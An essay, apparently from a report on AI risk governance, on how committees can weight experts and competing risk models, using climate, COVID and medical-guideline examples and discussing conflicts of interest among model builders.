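In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using each possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts ever received weight, and seven of them could get either none of the weight or all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke argues that giving experts no weight doesn't mean rejecting them, because a smaller group already represents what they know. But an AI risk committee that used such weights might let one member decide its entire verdict,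 and that member could be a builder.

### What could serve as seed questions for AI risk?

To find seed questions, Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining an experiment that would answer the real question, then looking for similar experiments that researchers have run but not published. For example, to learn how much an AI system helps criminals, a researcher would ideally give it to half of a large set of gangs. The nearest substitute is an unpublished uplift study, but few exist, and a panel needs about ten seed questions.

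Benchmark scores are much easier to find. Organisers could ask members what score the best AI system will reach on each of ten tests by the end of the year. But all ten answers depend on how fast AI improves, so the ten questions may provide little more information than one. The calibration score treats them as independent. In the extreme case where the ten outcomes always move together, they all fall in the same interval, and even an expert with perfectly honest and accurate percentiles would score at most 0.001.

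Benchmarks also test only part of what a member needs to know. In *Calibration and Information in Expert Resolution* (1988), Cooke, Max Mendel and Wim Thijs found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions didn't predict how they did on questions from their own field. A machine-learning researcher who can forecast benchmark scores may similarly be a poor judge of how criminal gangs recruit.

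Incident counts are closer to the harm. Members could forecast how many ransomware victims a security company will list next quarter, or how much insurers will pay out. These figures come quickly, but they depend on criminals and defenders as well as on AI, and the records seldom show whether an attacker used AI. A good score therefore shows that a member understands cybercrime, but not that they understand what AI adds to it. A change in how companies report attacks could also give a well-informed member a bad score.

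Other near-term forecasts could cover the steps in between, such as how many companies will adopt a particular defence, or whether criminals will advertise an AI hacking tool by a certain date. The last example has a yes-or-no answer, so it would need a different score from Cooke's. A mixture of all these questions would be better than any one kind. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as a limitation of Bayesian networks, and a mixed set of questions would at least show which members' ranges the committee should distrust.

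### How past AI forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament provides the most direct evidence on AI forecasts that have since resolved. Four of the questions it scored in 2025 concerned AI progress: three on benchmark scores and one on when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For an Olympiad gold by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

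Both groups underestimated the speed of progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more, despite their excellent records on other subjects. No weighting of the two groups could have fully corrected an error both made. Four questions on one theme are also a small sample, and people who expected rapid progress would have done well on all of them without understanding much else.

The two groups did about equally well across all 38 resolved questions, so weights based on the full set would have made little difference to the tournament's risk estimates. Weights based on only the four AI questions would have favoured the specialists, who gave the higher estimates. Averaging the specialists' median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 (12%) with the other group's (2.13%) gives 7.1%. If the specialists were given three-quarters of the weight for their better record on AI, the result would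 be 9.5%.

### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

Someone who is good at forecasting next year's benchmarks may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance of a disaster. The classical model cannot test this, partly because it doesn't score the extremes. Suppose two members give the same three percentiles ($10 million, $100 million and $1 billion) for the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks. One thinks the chance of damage above $1 trillion is 1 in 1,000, and the other thinks it is 1 in a million. If they also give the same percentiles on the seed questions, they will get the same weight, though they disagree a thousandfold about the outcome that matters most.

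Cooke chose an information score that is insensitive to extreme values, which is sensible for most of his studies because a few such values would otherwise dominate the score. A committee could also ask members for their 99.9th percentile, but it would need about 1,000 seed questions before it expected the true answer to exceed an accurate member's estimate even once.

Ordinary and catastrophic events may also have different causes. Ransomware counts reflect attacks by criminals who want money, while the worst attacks might come from people who want destruction. A member who extrapolates recent trends will do well on next quarter's count but may miss an unprecedented change. Weighting by record would give less influence to a member who forecasts quarterly counts poorly but understands that change, even though the committee most needs that member's judgment.

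Colson and Cooke acknowledge a similar gap in their own evidence. Researchers rarely observe the quantities that a panel met to estimate, so they test the weights on other seed questions. The seed questions and the final questions can be quite alike in a study of food safety, but they are much less alike for AI catastrophes.

### Who chooses the seed questions?

If weights depend on seed questions, advocates have a reason to argue about which questions to use. Suppose an AI specialist thinks AI will add $575 million to yearly ransomware damage, and a cybercrime specialist thinks it will add $125 million. On ten questions about benchmarks, the AI specialist's results match expert A's in the earlier table, and the cybercrime specialist's match expert B's. On ten questions about incidents, the results are reversed. If their ranges are equally narrow, whoever does better gets 89% of the weight.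 The committee's figure is then $526 million with benchmark questions and $174 million with incident questions, although the two members' records differ by only two answers outside the range.

Each of the two members can sincerely say that their own field is the one that matters, and the committee may not notice that it has settled the dispute by choosing the test questions. Cooke and colleagues say that the ice-sheet team, like many others, spent more time agreeing on the best seed questions than producing them.

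Employees of AI developers also have an advantage on benchmark questions, because they may know the scores of their employer's unreleased systems. They would earn weight for inside information rather than judgement, and that weight would then apply to a risk estimate in which their employer has a stake. Organisers could exclude questions whose answers a member might already know or be able to influence, but that would rule out many of the most relevant ones.

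It is safer to have someone with no risk model under review write a large pool of questions, divided in advance between AI, attackers and defenders. The organisers should draw the seed questions at random from each part and fix the set before they see any estimates. They can then recalculate the result with each part left out in turn, and publish these results next to the equal-weight figure. Colson and Cooke suggest that a panel might use equal weights if its performance weights do better only on the questions used to set them. An AI risk committee could also use equal weights whenever leaving out one kind of question changes its decision.

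## How should competing models be combined when no outcome can score them?

To weight members by their record, the organisers need to ask questions whose answers they will learn. A committee could instead weight the risk models themselves. Suppose three risk models estimate the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack in any one year. Two give 10% and the third gives 2%, so the plain average is 7.3%. The committee wants to know whether other weights would be better, but it has no attacks to test the models against.

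### Bayesian model averaging

The standard statistical method is Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by the probability that it is the true one:

p(Δ | y) = Σ p(Δ | Mₖ, y) × p(Mₖ | y)

Here Δ is the quantity the committee wants to know, y is the data and Mₖ is one of the models. The weight p(Mₖ | y) is proportional to p(Mₖ) × p(y | Mₖ). The first factor is the probability the committee gave the model before seeing the data, and the second is the probability of the data if the model is right.

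Suppose the committee initially considers the three risk models equally likely, and five years pass without an attack. This outcome had a 59% chance under each of the two higher models and a 90% chance under the lower one. The lower model's weight therefore rises from 33% to 43%, and the combined estimate falls from 7.3% to 6.5%. If there had been exactly one attack in those years, the estimate would have risen to 9%.

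Jackson and colleagues suggest Bayesian model averaging for AI risk, a method that gives each model a starting weight and updates it as data arrive. They point to its success in weather forecasting, where forecasters can check yesterday's forecast against today's weather. With no data, the weights stay where the committee set them at the start, so the result is only an average of its members' opinions about the models.

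More data would not solve every problem, because the weights can depend heavily on how wide a range each model allows for its inputs (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*). Making a range ten times wider can cut a model's weight to about a tenth, even if the model's estimates barely change. The method can therefore penalise a builder who is candid about uncertainty.

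The method also assumes that one of the models is true. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) points out that if none is, the method eventually gives all the weight to the closest one, however close the others are. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 5% a year, and one model estimates 2% while another estimates 10%. The 2% model is very slightly closer by the usual statistical measure of distance, so with enough data the committee would report 2%, although a mixture with 37.5% of the weight on the 10% model would give exactly 5%.

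Yao and colleagues recommend "stacking", which weights the models so that their combination best predicts data left out when fitting them. Stacking would find the right mixture, but it needs outcomes too. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a defence of the older method, that a weighted average can come close to the truth even when none of the models is correct. This is a good reason to average, but a committee without data still wouldn't know which weights to use.

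The committee should also combine the models' probabilities first and then choose the best action, rather than average the actions the models recommend. *Aggregation of Pareto Optimal Models* (Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi, 2021) shows that averaging sensible decision rules can produce a rule that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. For example, one risk model might imply spending the whole security budget on email filters, and another on checking suppliers. If each defence works only when fully funded, splitting the budget wastes the money.

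### When models share assumptions

Suppose the two models that give 10% share experts, a benchmark and most of their attack steps. Their agreement is then weak evidence. If the committee treats them as one family and gives each family half the weight, the estimate falls from 7.3% to 6%.

Bayesian model averaging doesn't automatically correct for overlap between models from the same family. If two of three models belong to one family and a committee gives all three equal prior probabilities, that family starts with two-thirds of the weight.

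Under weighting by model, builders can pull the average toward their own estimate by publishing more variants, without exaggerating any estimate. If the builders of the higher models publish three more variants, there will be five models at 10% and one at 2%, and the average will rise to 8.7%. Weighting by family keeps it at 6%. Extra variants give a model more weight, much as extra committee seats for its builders would.

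Dependence between models also limits how much a committee can learn by commissioning more of them. If the errors of ten equally accurate models have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of 1.8 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise that number above two.

Deciding what counts as a family is harder. Two models may give similar results because one builder copied the other, or because both independently found the right answer. A builder whose model gives an unusually low figure also benefits from describing all the higher ones as a single family. The committee can reduce this temptation by listing each model's experts, data, benchmarks and attack steps, and grouping the models before it sees their results.

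### One vote per climate model

Climate scientists have faced this problem for decades. Research groups run their models on the same emissions scenarios, and scientists have usually given every model equal weight when combining the results. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, argue that this "model democracy" rests on four assumptions, none of which strictly holds: the models are reasonably independent, they are equally plausible, they are distributed around the truth, and their range represents the real uncertainty.

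They propose to weight each model in proportion to

exp(−(Dᵢ/a)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(Sᵢⱼ/b)²))

Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. The sum covers all the other models. The constants a and b determine how quickly a model's weight falls as it gets farther from the observations or closer to another model. Two identical models split the weight that one would get, so submitting a copy gains nothing.

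An AI risk committee cannot calculate the numerator of this formula without outcomes, but it could calculate the denominator from the models' assumptions. Suppose the distance between the two higher cyberattack models is half of b, and the third model is far from both. If the committee leaves out the numerator, the third model gets 47% of the weight, and the estimate is 6.2%. A committee whose members disagree about which models belong together can use this sliding scale instead of putting each model inside or outside a family.

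For some questions, weighting all models equally is clearly wrong. Knutti and colleagues examined projections of September Arctic sea ice in which some climate models simulated almost no ice today and others simulated more ice in 2100 than satellites measure now. Under a medium emissions scenario, the unweighted range was too wide to support a conclusion, while the weighted range indicated a nearly ice-free September by 2100.

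Knutti and colleagues couldn't check the weighting against outcomes in 2100, so they treated each model in turn as the truth and used the others to predict it. If a 90% range contained the "true" result much less than 90% of the time, the weighting was too aggressive. They used this test to choose the constant a. The test can mislead when models share an error or are near-copies of one another. Using only one model per institution would have made the final ranges about 20% wider.

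An AI risk committee could run the same test by treating one risk model as the truth, using it to simulate the results of an uplift study, and weighting the other models by how well they predict those results. If their weighted average is no closer to the first model's damage figure than their equal-weight average, a real uplift study would probably be a poor basis for weights.

Knutti and colleagues also give reasons not to weight models. A model that matches today's climate may not predict the future well, relying on a few models is risky, and some scientists think it inappropriate for an international assessment to eliminate a country's model. They say that when nobody knows which observations matter, counting every model equally may be the safest choice. They want anyone who uses weights to publish the unweighted result as well.

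Two later studies show how much the choice of observations and method can matter. *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance* (Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2020) weighted 33 models by their independence and by how well they matched five features of the climate from 1980 to 2014. Under very high emissions, this lowered the average warming expected by the end of the century from 4.1°C to 3.7°C. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (Jiang, Shi and Raftery, 2026) weighted 37 models by how well they matched global temperatures from 2016 to 2024, and reported more warming than the unweighted models gave.

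Nine years is a short record, and Jiang and colleagues' weights depend heavily on it. If one model's errors have twice the variance of another's, it gets only about a twenty-third of the weight. There is no sign that either team chose its observations to get a particular answer. But an advocate who was free to choose between the two methods could decide the direction of the correction.

### The models that warm too fast

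The dispute over weighting climate models became more pressing when the latest generation appeared. In 18% of them, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by more than 5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, considers warming of 2.5°C to 4°C likely. Many of these "hot models" also reproduce past temperatures poorly.

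In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped giving every climate model equal weight in its projections of global temperature. It combined studies that weighted models by how well they matched past warming with a simpler model based on several kinds of evidence. According to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), the resulting projections of warming by 2100 were 0.2°C to 0.7°C lower than the plain average, depending on emissions.

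The IPCC's method didn't provide the local and daily projections that many researchers need. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022), in *Climate simulations*, warned that studies averaging all the models were therefore overstating climate change. They proposed a simple screen that keeps only models that warm by 1.4°C to 2.2°C by the time gradually rising carbon dioxide has doubled. This discards about 40% of them.

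Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022) objected in a letter titled *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. WMO's *Impact studies should include high-sensitivity climate models* (2024) reports a study's argument that global warming is not always the only good guide to regional change, so a model that warms too fast overall may still be useful for a particular region. In *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement*, Williams and Grant (2024) defend the hotter models with examples from warm periods in the distant past.

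The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, because Hausfather and colleagues also want to keep the hot models for studying unlikely but severe outcomes. They also suggest keeping them by using each model's results for a world 2°C warmer and estimating separately when the world will reach that temperature. An AI risk committee could do something similar if two risk models disagree about how many criminal gangs AI will attract. It could use each model to estimate how much damage 400 gangs would do, and then estimate the number of gangs separately.

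Both sides of this dispute included model builders. Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors, directed the NASA institute that makes one of the climate models, and NASA wrote in its summary of the article that this model "fortunately" agreed with the IPCC. Timothy Andrews, who co-signed the reply, worked at Britain's Met Office, whose model was among the hottest. These connections don't make the arguments wrong, and outsiders can compare both models with temperature records.

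### Covid forecasts

Epidemiologists had far more outcomes to check their models against. During the pandemic, more than 90 research groups sent forecasts to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared the combined forecast with 27 individual models. The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate, while about a third of the individual models failed to beat a naive baseline.

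The Hub could have weighted teams by their recent accuracy. Ray and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States* and concluded that a plain median was a good choice. Teams' relative accuracy changed over time, and data problems occasionally made a forecast badly wrong. Weighting by accuracy could help when some teams had consistently done well.

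If treating models equally is hard to beat even when new outcomes arrive every week, it is a reasonable starting point for AI risk models, which have almost no outcomes to be scored against. But combining forecasts does not protect against errors that most teams share. *Challenges of COVID-19 case forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) found that case forecasts did worst when case numbers were changing quickly. While some of the largest waves were growing, ranges that should have contained 95% of the outcomes contained fewer than half. A set of AI risk models could fail in the same way if there were a sudden jump in what criminals can do with AI.

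In Britain, the modelling subgroup that advised the government's scientists, SPI-M-O, included the university and public health teams whose outputs it combined. It regularly agreed on a range for R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. An R above 1 means the epidemic is growing. Nobody can observe R directly, so the subgroup could not wait for the true value and score each team's estimate against it.

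When statisticians combine estimates, they usually give more weight to those with narrower ranges. In *Statistical methods used to combine the effective reproduction number, R(t), and other related measures of COVID-19 in the UK*, Maishman and colleagues (2022) preferred equal weights, since a team's range might be narrow only because its model left out some of the uncertainty.

The choice of weights can change the conclusion. Suppose one team estimates an epidemic's reproduction number, R, at 0.9 with a standard error of 0.02, and another estimates 1.2 with a standard error of 0.1. The usual method, weighting by inverse variance, gives the first estimate 25 times as much weight and puts R at 0.91, so the epidemic appears to be shrinking. Equal weights put R at 1.05, so it appears to be growing.

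With equal weights, a team could not gain influence by overstating its certainty. Statisticians from the government's defence laboratory helped combine the estimates, so the teams did not control the whole calculation. But the teams discussed their estimates and agreed on the published range together, which left room for persuasion. No published study appears to have tested whether teams pressed for their own estimates in those meetings. The teams also met often and saw new data on hospital admissions and deaths, which would have made a persistent bias easier to notice than on an AI risk committee.

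### Model, discuss, model again

*Harnessing multiple models for outbreak management* (Shea, Runge and colleagues, 2020) proposes a more formal procedure. Several teams independently model the same set of possible measures. They then compare results in a structured discussion, revise their models separately and run them again before anyone combines the results. The procedure resembles the IDEA protocol, except that teams can revise the structure of their models as well as their numbers.

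The discussion is meant to remove misunderstandings while preserving real scientific disagreement. In the cyberattack example, the third builder might discover that she had estimated the chance of an attack over one year and the other two had estimated it over five, a mistake that no weighting scheme would have revealed. A 2% chance each year is about a 9.6% chance over five years, so the models would almost agree.

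Teams might also abandon differences worth keeping, as the two groups of experts in the cyber risk pilot may have done. A committee can guard against this by publishing the results from before and after the discussion, with each team's reasons for its changes. The reasons matter because a team's move toward the others is informative when the team found an error, but not when it felt exposed.

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues report trying this approach early in the pandemic. Seventeen models estimated what would happen in a medium-sized American county under different plans for reopening workplaces. Their estimates of the number of infections varied widely, but they ranked the plans in much the same order. The combined projections also agreed well with what later happened in similar counties. These results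 are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group of teams that skipped the discussion, so we can't tell how much the discussion helped.

### Combining forecasts about AI

In January 2023 Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried to combine published forecasts of when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla) divided the forecasts into models based on detailed assumptions about AI, models based mainly on historical patterns, and forecasts based on judgement. Epoch's staff then weighted the forecasts by how convincing they found them.

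The groups' highest-rated forecasts gave very different dates. Ajeya Cotra's model, which used comparisons with the brain and evolution to estimate the computing power needed, had a median of 2052. Tom Davidson's model, which relied on the record of earlier research efforts, had a median after 2100. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters, gave 2043.

Epoch's staff acknowledged that the exercise was subjective, and they published the weights so readers could substitute their own. But the weights measured how persuasive the staff found each forecast, and no outcome could show whether those weights were right. The forecasts were also not fully independent. Cotra and Davidson both worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was a major funder of Epoch, and the Samotsvety forecasters had probably read the other two reports. A committee would want to know about these connections, although they don't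 show that the staff favoured their funder's work.

Cotra's model also no longer reflected her own views. She had written in August 2022 that her personal median had moved to about 2040. A committee that combines published models should therefore ask each model's builder whether they still believe it.

Epoch's exercise was about when AI would arrive and is now mainly of historical interest. Since then, no one appears to have published a combination of separately built models of the harm from AI. Jackson and colleagues recommended combining models in 2026 but did not do it. Several teams would first have to model the same scenario over the same period and report the same kind of result. The two main approaches to AI risk modelling do not yet do this.

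### One figure, a spread or a ranking

Even a well-chosen average can hide what a decision-maker most needs to know. In 2007, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out the possibility that ice would flow faster from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel thought scientists understood this too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper limit. The panel explained the omission in its report and said that the ice could add another 10 to 20 centimetres if its flow increased in step with warming, and that larger increases were possible.

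Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised this approach in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), arguing that the search for agreement had kept the most worrying possibilities out of the headline figures. They wanted the IPCC to give more attention to uncertainty and to views outside the consensus. A reader who remembered only "59 centimetres" would have treated the unknown contribution as zero. The danger also seemed to have shrunk, because the 2001 report's range had gone up to 88 centimetres.

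The reply is that policy needs a usable number. An engineer has to build a sea wall to a specific height, and she can't work out that height from "larger values cannot be excluded." If the experts won't choose a figure, someone who knows less will choose one, or an advocate will quote whichever end of the range suits their case.

Publishing a range of model results can also mislead people. In October 2020, British officials showed the public several teams' scenarios for deaths that winter. The highest passed 4,000 a day and received much of the attention, although it was already out of date. A range of model results doesn't give the probability that the truth lies within it. If three risk models give 2%, 10% and 10%, the truth could easily be 1% or 20%.

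The IPCC's 2021 report used a workable compromise for sea level rise. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, then added in its summary that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out because of uncertainty about the ice sheets. An engineer designing an ordinary sea wall can use the likely range, and someone planning a coastal nuclear plant can consider the higher figure. An AI risk committee could similarly report a minority view that has evidence behind it and would change the decision, even if most members think it unlikely. The minority should write the description of its view, because the majority has an interest in making it sound weak.

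A ranking is enough when the committee only has to choose between measures. Suppose one risk model estimates that better backups would prevent $60 million of ransomware damage a year and better email filters $40 million, while another estimates $300 million and $150 million. Backups rank first in both, so a regulator who can afford only one of two equally priced measures can choose backups without settling which model is right. But the ranking doesn't show whether backups are worth buying at all. If they cost $100 million a year, they are worth buying only under the second model.

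When the decision depends on a threshold, the committee can report how far the models' weights would have to change to reverse it. In an earlier example, a safeguard was worth buying if the chance of an attack was above 5%. Weighting the three cyberattack models equally gives a 7.3% chance, and weighting by family gives 6%, so the safeguard is worth buying either way. It stops being worth buying only if the two higher models together should get less than 37.5% of the weight. A minister can use that figure without knowing how to average models, and a critic who wants to reverse the decision has to explain why those models should get so little weight.

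## Should the people who built the models have a vote?

Every method of combining risk models leaves someone to decide which models belong to one family, how much weight each gets and how the report describes a minority view. If builders sit on the committee, they make those decisions about their own work. A committee can limit their part in five ways, listed from the mildest to the most severe:

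1. Disclosure: builders declare their interests and otherwise take part like everyone else.
2. Recusal: builders withdraw from the discussion or vote on their own model but vote on everything else.
3. Testimony without a vote: builders present their models and answer questions, like the proponents in an earthquake study, and other people decide.
4. Full exclusion: the committee reads what builders have published but doesn't hear from them.
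5. Random assignment: organisers draw the judges by lot from a qualified pool, so builders and their employers also lose any say over who judges them.

### Does declaring an interest help?

Disclosure is easy and lets the committee keep using everyone's expertise. In theory, it also lets the audience discount what an interested person says. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only from a distance, with help from advisers who had examined it closely. Advisers who earned more when the volunteer's guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 when the incentive was not disclosed to the volunteers, and about $24 when it was.

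The volunteers took roughly $3 off the advice when they didn't know about the incentive and $6 off when they did. Disclosure made them more sceptical, but the advisers' exaggeration grew by more than the discount did. The advisers may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, as the builder does in Crawford and Sobel's model. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate once they had given fair warning.

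Disclosure works better when people can still avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest turned it down more often if they would have to disclose it. A committee that announces its disclosure rules before it recruits might therefore persuade a candidate to give up a consultancy. But a candidate who built one of the models can't avoid the conflict, because the work is already done.

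Declaration forms that ask only about personal income also miss indirect ties. Patient representatives on American drug committees rarely take money directly from drug companies. But *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives on FDA advisory committees* (2026) cites estimates that 68% of patient advocacy organisations receive donations from the industry, and that 12% get more than half their funding from it. An AI researcher may similarly have no income from a developer but work for a charity that depends on money from one, or from a foundation with firm views about AI risk.

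### Votes on American drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs. Because members declare their financial interests, researchers can compare those interests with the votes. *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) did this for 1,379 members and almost 16,000 votes over 15 years. Compared with members who had no ties, members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favour, and members who sat on that company's advisory board and no competitor's had about five times the odds. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no reliable bias.

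Other researchers have concluded that such conflicts rarely matter. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) found that excluding members with conflicts would have made most votes less favourable to the drug but not changed which side had the majority. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that a later paper reached a similar view.

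Most of these findings are compatible, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose eleven members vote independently, and a member without ties has a 60% chance of supporting the drug. A member with ties only to the company then has about a 69% chance, or 88% if she sits on its advisory board. Her vote decides the outcome only when the other ten split evenly, which happens 20% of the time if none of them has ties. If she replaces a member without ties, the drug's chance of a majority therefore rises by about 2 percentage points, or 6 if she is on the advisory board. When an AI risk committee averages its members' estimates, however, any exaggeration moves the mean.

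As with expert witnesses, companies may pick people who already agree with them, so the records can't show that the ties caused the votes. Still, Pham-Kanter's results suggest that an exclusive tie may be more compromising than multiple ties. A rule that simply counted ties might get this backwards, by treating an evaluator who works for four AI developers as more compromised than one who depends on a single developer.

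The FDA has long allowed some committee members with conflicts of interest to take part. According to *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (2006), the agency issued waivers when the interest was so small that it was unlikely to affect a member's integrity, or when the need for the member's services outweighed the conflict. An AI risk committee would constantly have to weigh members' conflicts against the need for their services, because qualified judges are so scarce.

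### The chest physicians' policy

On many AI risk committees, model builders will be more attached to their own work than to any company. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, calls this problem "intellectual bias" and treats it separately from financial conflict. The American College of Chest Physicians went further and gave the two equal emphasis in the ninth edition of its guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. It defined an intellectual conflict as academic work that could attach someone to a point of view, such as a grant or research directly related to a recommendation.

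The college turned away 13 of 150 nominees because of excessive financial conflicts. It then chose a methodologist (a specialist in weighing evidence) with no conflicts to lead each chapter. Experts on blood clots could help prepare and interpret the evidence, but they were not supposed to vote on a recommendation in which they had a serious conflict, or to join the discussion that settled it.

Ignacio Neumann studied the policy for his doctoral thesis at McMaster University. He and his colleagues interviewed eight methodologists and seven leading experts, and six of each said that the panels had followed the restrictions loosely. One methodologist admitted being lenient and letting everybody go on commenting. One expert thought that people who were aware of their conflicts might have held back from strong advocacy, which would be a benefit of disclosure even without enforcement.

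The panels became more cautious, making 33% of their recommendations "strong", compared with 64% in the previous edition. The conflict policy doesn't fully explain the change, because the methodologists also applied a stricter system for grading evidence. Everyone interviewed, including experts who resented losing authority, thought that having an unconflicted methodologist was an improvement. Neumann and colleagues suspect that the methodologists' leadership had more effect than the restrictions on voting.

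All the methodologists thought that intellectual conflicts could cause bias, but only five of the ten leading experts did, and one of the others called the idea "just for show". Some experts pointed out that the methodologists had built careers on the grading system and had a stake in it too. They had a point, and three of the five researchers who studied the policy declared the same stake. One of them, Gordon Guyatt, had also helped to design the policy.

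### Who abstained when nobody could see?

Most of the 628 recommendations never came to a formal vote. The panels took nine disputed questions to a final conference, where members voted anonymously with electronic keypads. The organisers repeatedly told members not to vote on questions where they had a conflict of interest. When the vote counts looked too high, Neumann and colleagues surveyed all 67 people who had attended and searched their publications for conflicts.

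On eight of the questions, members with conflicts made up 6% to 39% of those present. On one of these, about specialised clinics, all 14 members with conflicts abstained. On the other seven, the share who abstained ranged from one in 19 to one in three.

The researchers then asked whether the improper votes could have changed any results, assuming the worst case, in which every such vote went to the winning side. If a proposal passed by 30 votes to 20, for example, and 15 of the voters should have abstained, the vote without them could have been 15 to 20. On that assumption, the result might have changed on two of the eight questions. Nobody knows how the ineligible members voted, so the true effect could be zero.

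These figures mostly cover financial conflicts. The researchers found only two intellectual conflicts, because they counted only people who had co-written a trial directly relevant to the question. Some members may also have forgotten a consultancy or judged it irrelevant. Still, an honour system failed on seven questions out of eight among professionals who had heard the rule repeatedly.

Anonymous voting makes it easier to disagree, but it also hides a model builder who votes when she should abstain. A committee can prevent this and keep votes anonymous by having its voting software send ballots only to eligible members. The chair would then know who could vote on each question without learning how anyone voted.

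### When recusal turns into losing the vote

Other medical panels restrict researchers in similar ways. The *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society* barred members from voting on recommendations if they had written papers used as evidence, but relied on them to declare this themselves. The *Saudi Critical Care Society clinical practice guidelines on the prevention of venous thromboembolism in adults with trauma* had the chairs review declarations, and barred people who had led directly relevant research from voting on that topic. The Saudi rule is safer because it doesn't leave the decision to the person with the conflict.

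Recusal suits medical panels because a guideline covers many separate questions. A specialist who ran a trial of one drug can step aside for that recommendation and vote on the rest. But rival AI risk models address the same question, so a builder who steps aside only for her own model can still help it by scoring the others lower.

A member who abstains only from scoring her own model can still raise its weight by giving its rivals low scores. Suppose five members score three models out of ten, and each model's weight is proportional to its average score. Four members give every model 6. The fifth built model A, so she doesn't score it, but she gives B and C only 2 each. The averages are 6, 5.2 and 5.2, and A's weight rises from 33% to 37%. The Japanese rule on financial ties prevents this by also covering competing companies. If an AI risk committee did the same for rival models, a builder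 would have no models left to score, and could testify but not vote.

### The price of exclusion

The Guidelines International Network, a body of organisations that write medical guidelines, tells its members to do everything possible to keep people with direct financial conflicts or relevant indirect ones out of guideline development, according to I.M. Matters' *Principles issued for managing conflicts of interest during guideline development* (2015). This is easier in medicine than in AI risk modeling, because medicine has far more specialists to choose from.

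Excluding the builders removes their bias, but it can still make the estimate less accurate because fewer qualified judges remain. Suppose nine people are qualified to estimate the chance that an attack step succeeds, and six of them are builders. Each person's estimate has an independent random error, typically 10 percentage points. If only the three outsiders take part, their average is typically off by 5.8 points. If all nine take part, the random error shrinks to 3.3 points, but any bias the builders share also affects the average.

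| Builders' shared lean | Typical error, all nine | Typical error, outsiders only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 points | 5.8 points |
| 6 points | 5.2 points | 5.8 points |
| 10 points | 7.5 points | 5.8 points |

Excluding the builders makes the committee more accurate only if they lean toward their own models by more than about 7 points. That threshold would be higher if builders know more than outsiders, and lower if the outsiders' errors are much smaller than 10 points. Nobody has measured how far builders of AI risk models lean, although designers of violence-prediction tools reported better results for their own tools.

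The example assumes that the builders either vote or are excluded entirely. If the three outsiders hear all six builders before making their estimates, they can use much of what the builders know without averaging in the builders' numbers. They may also absorb some of the builders' bias, especially if one builder is more persuasive than the others. Still, letting the builders testify but not vote seems better than making them full members or not hearing from them at all, provided that the committee can find enough competent outsiders to judge the models.

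Excluding experts from the vote can also discourage them from taking part. Some experts on the chest physicians' panels felt so cut off that they never fully engaged. In two of the 14 chapters, the methodologist and the leading expert fell out, and those involved said they were unwilling to work on the next edition. A builder who spends weeks explaining her model but cannot vote may likewise refuse a second invitation.

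Experts excluded from a committee keep their influence elsewhere. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* describes how the first author of the eighth edition had a restricted role in the ninth because of financial and intellectual conflicts. Three months after the ninth edition, a Canadian guide to preventing clots came out with the same person as first author. The article argues that this guide exaggerated the benefit of treatment. An AI company whose staff can't sit on a committee can also publish its own risk model on the day the committee reports.

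### Climate authors who assess their own work

The IPCC's authors review the scientific literature in their field, including their own papers. In 2010, after the IPCC admitted an error about how soon Himalayan glaciers could disappear, it and the United Nations asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the IPCC's procedures.

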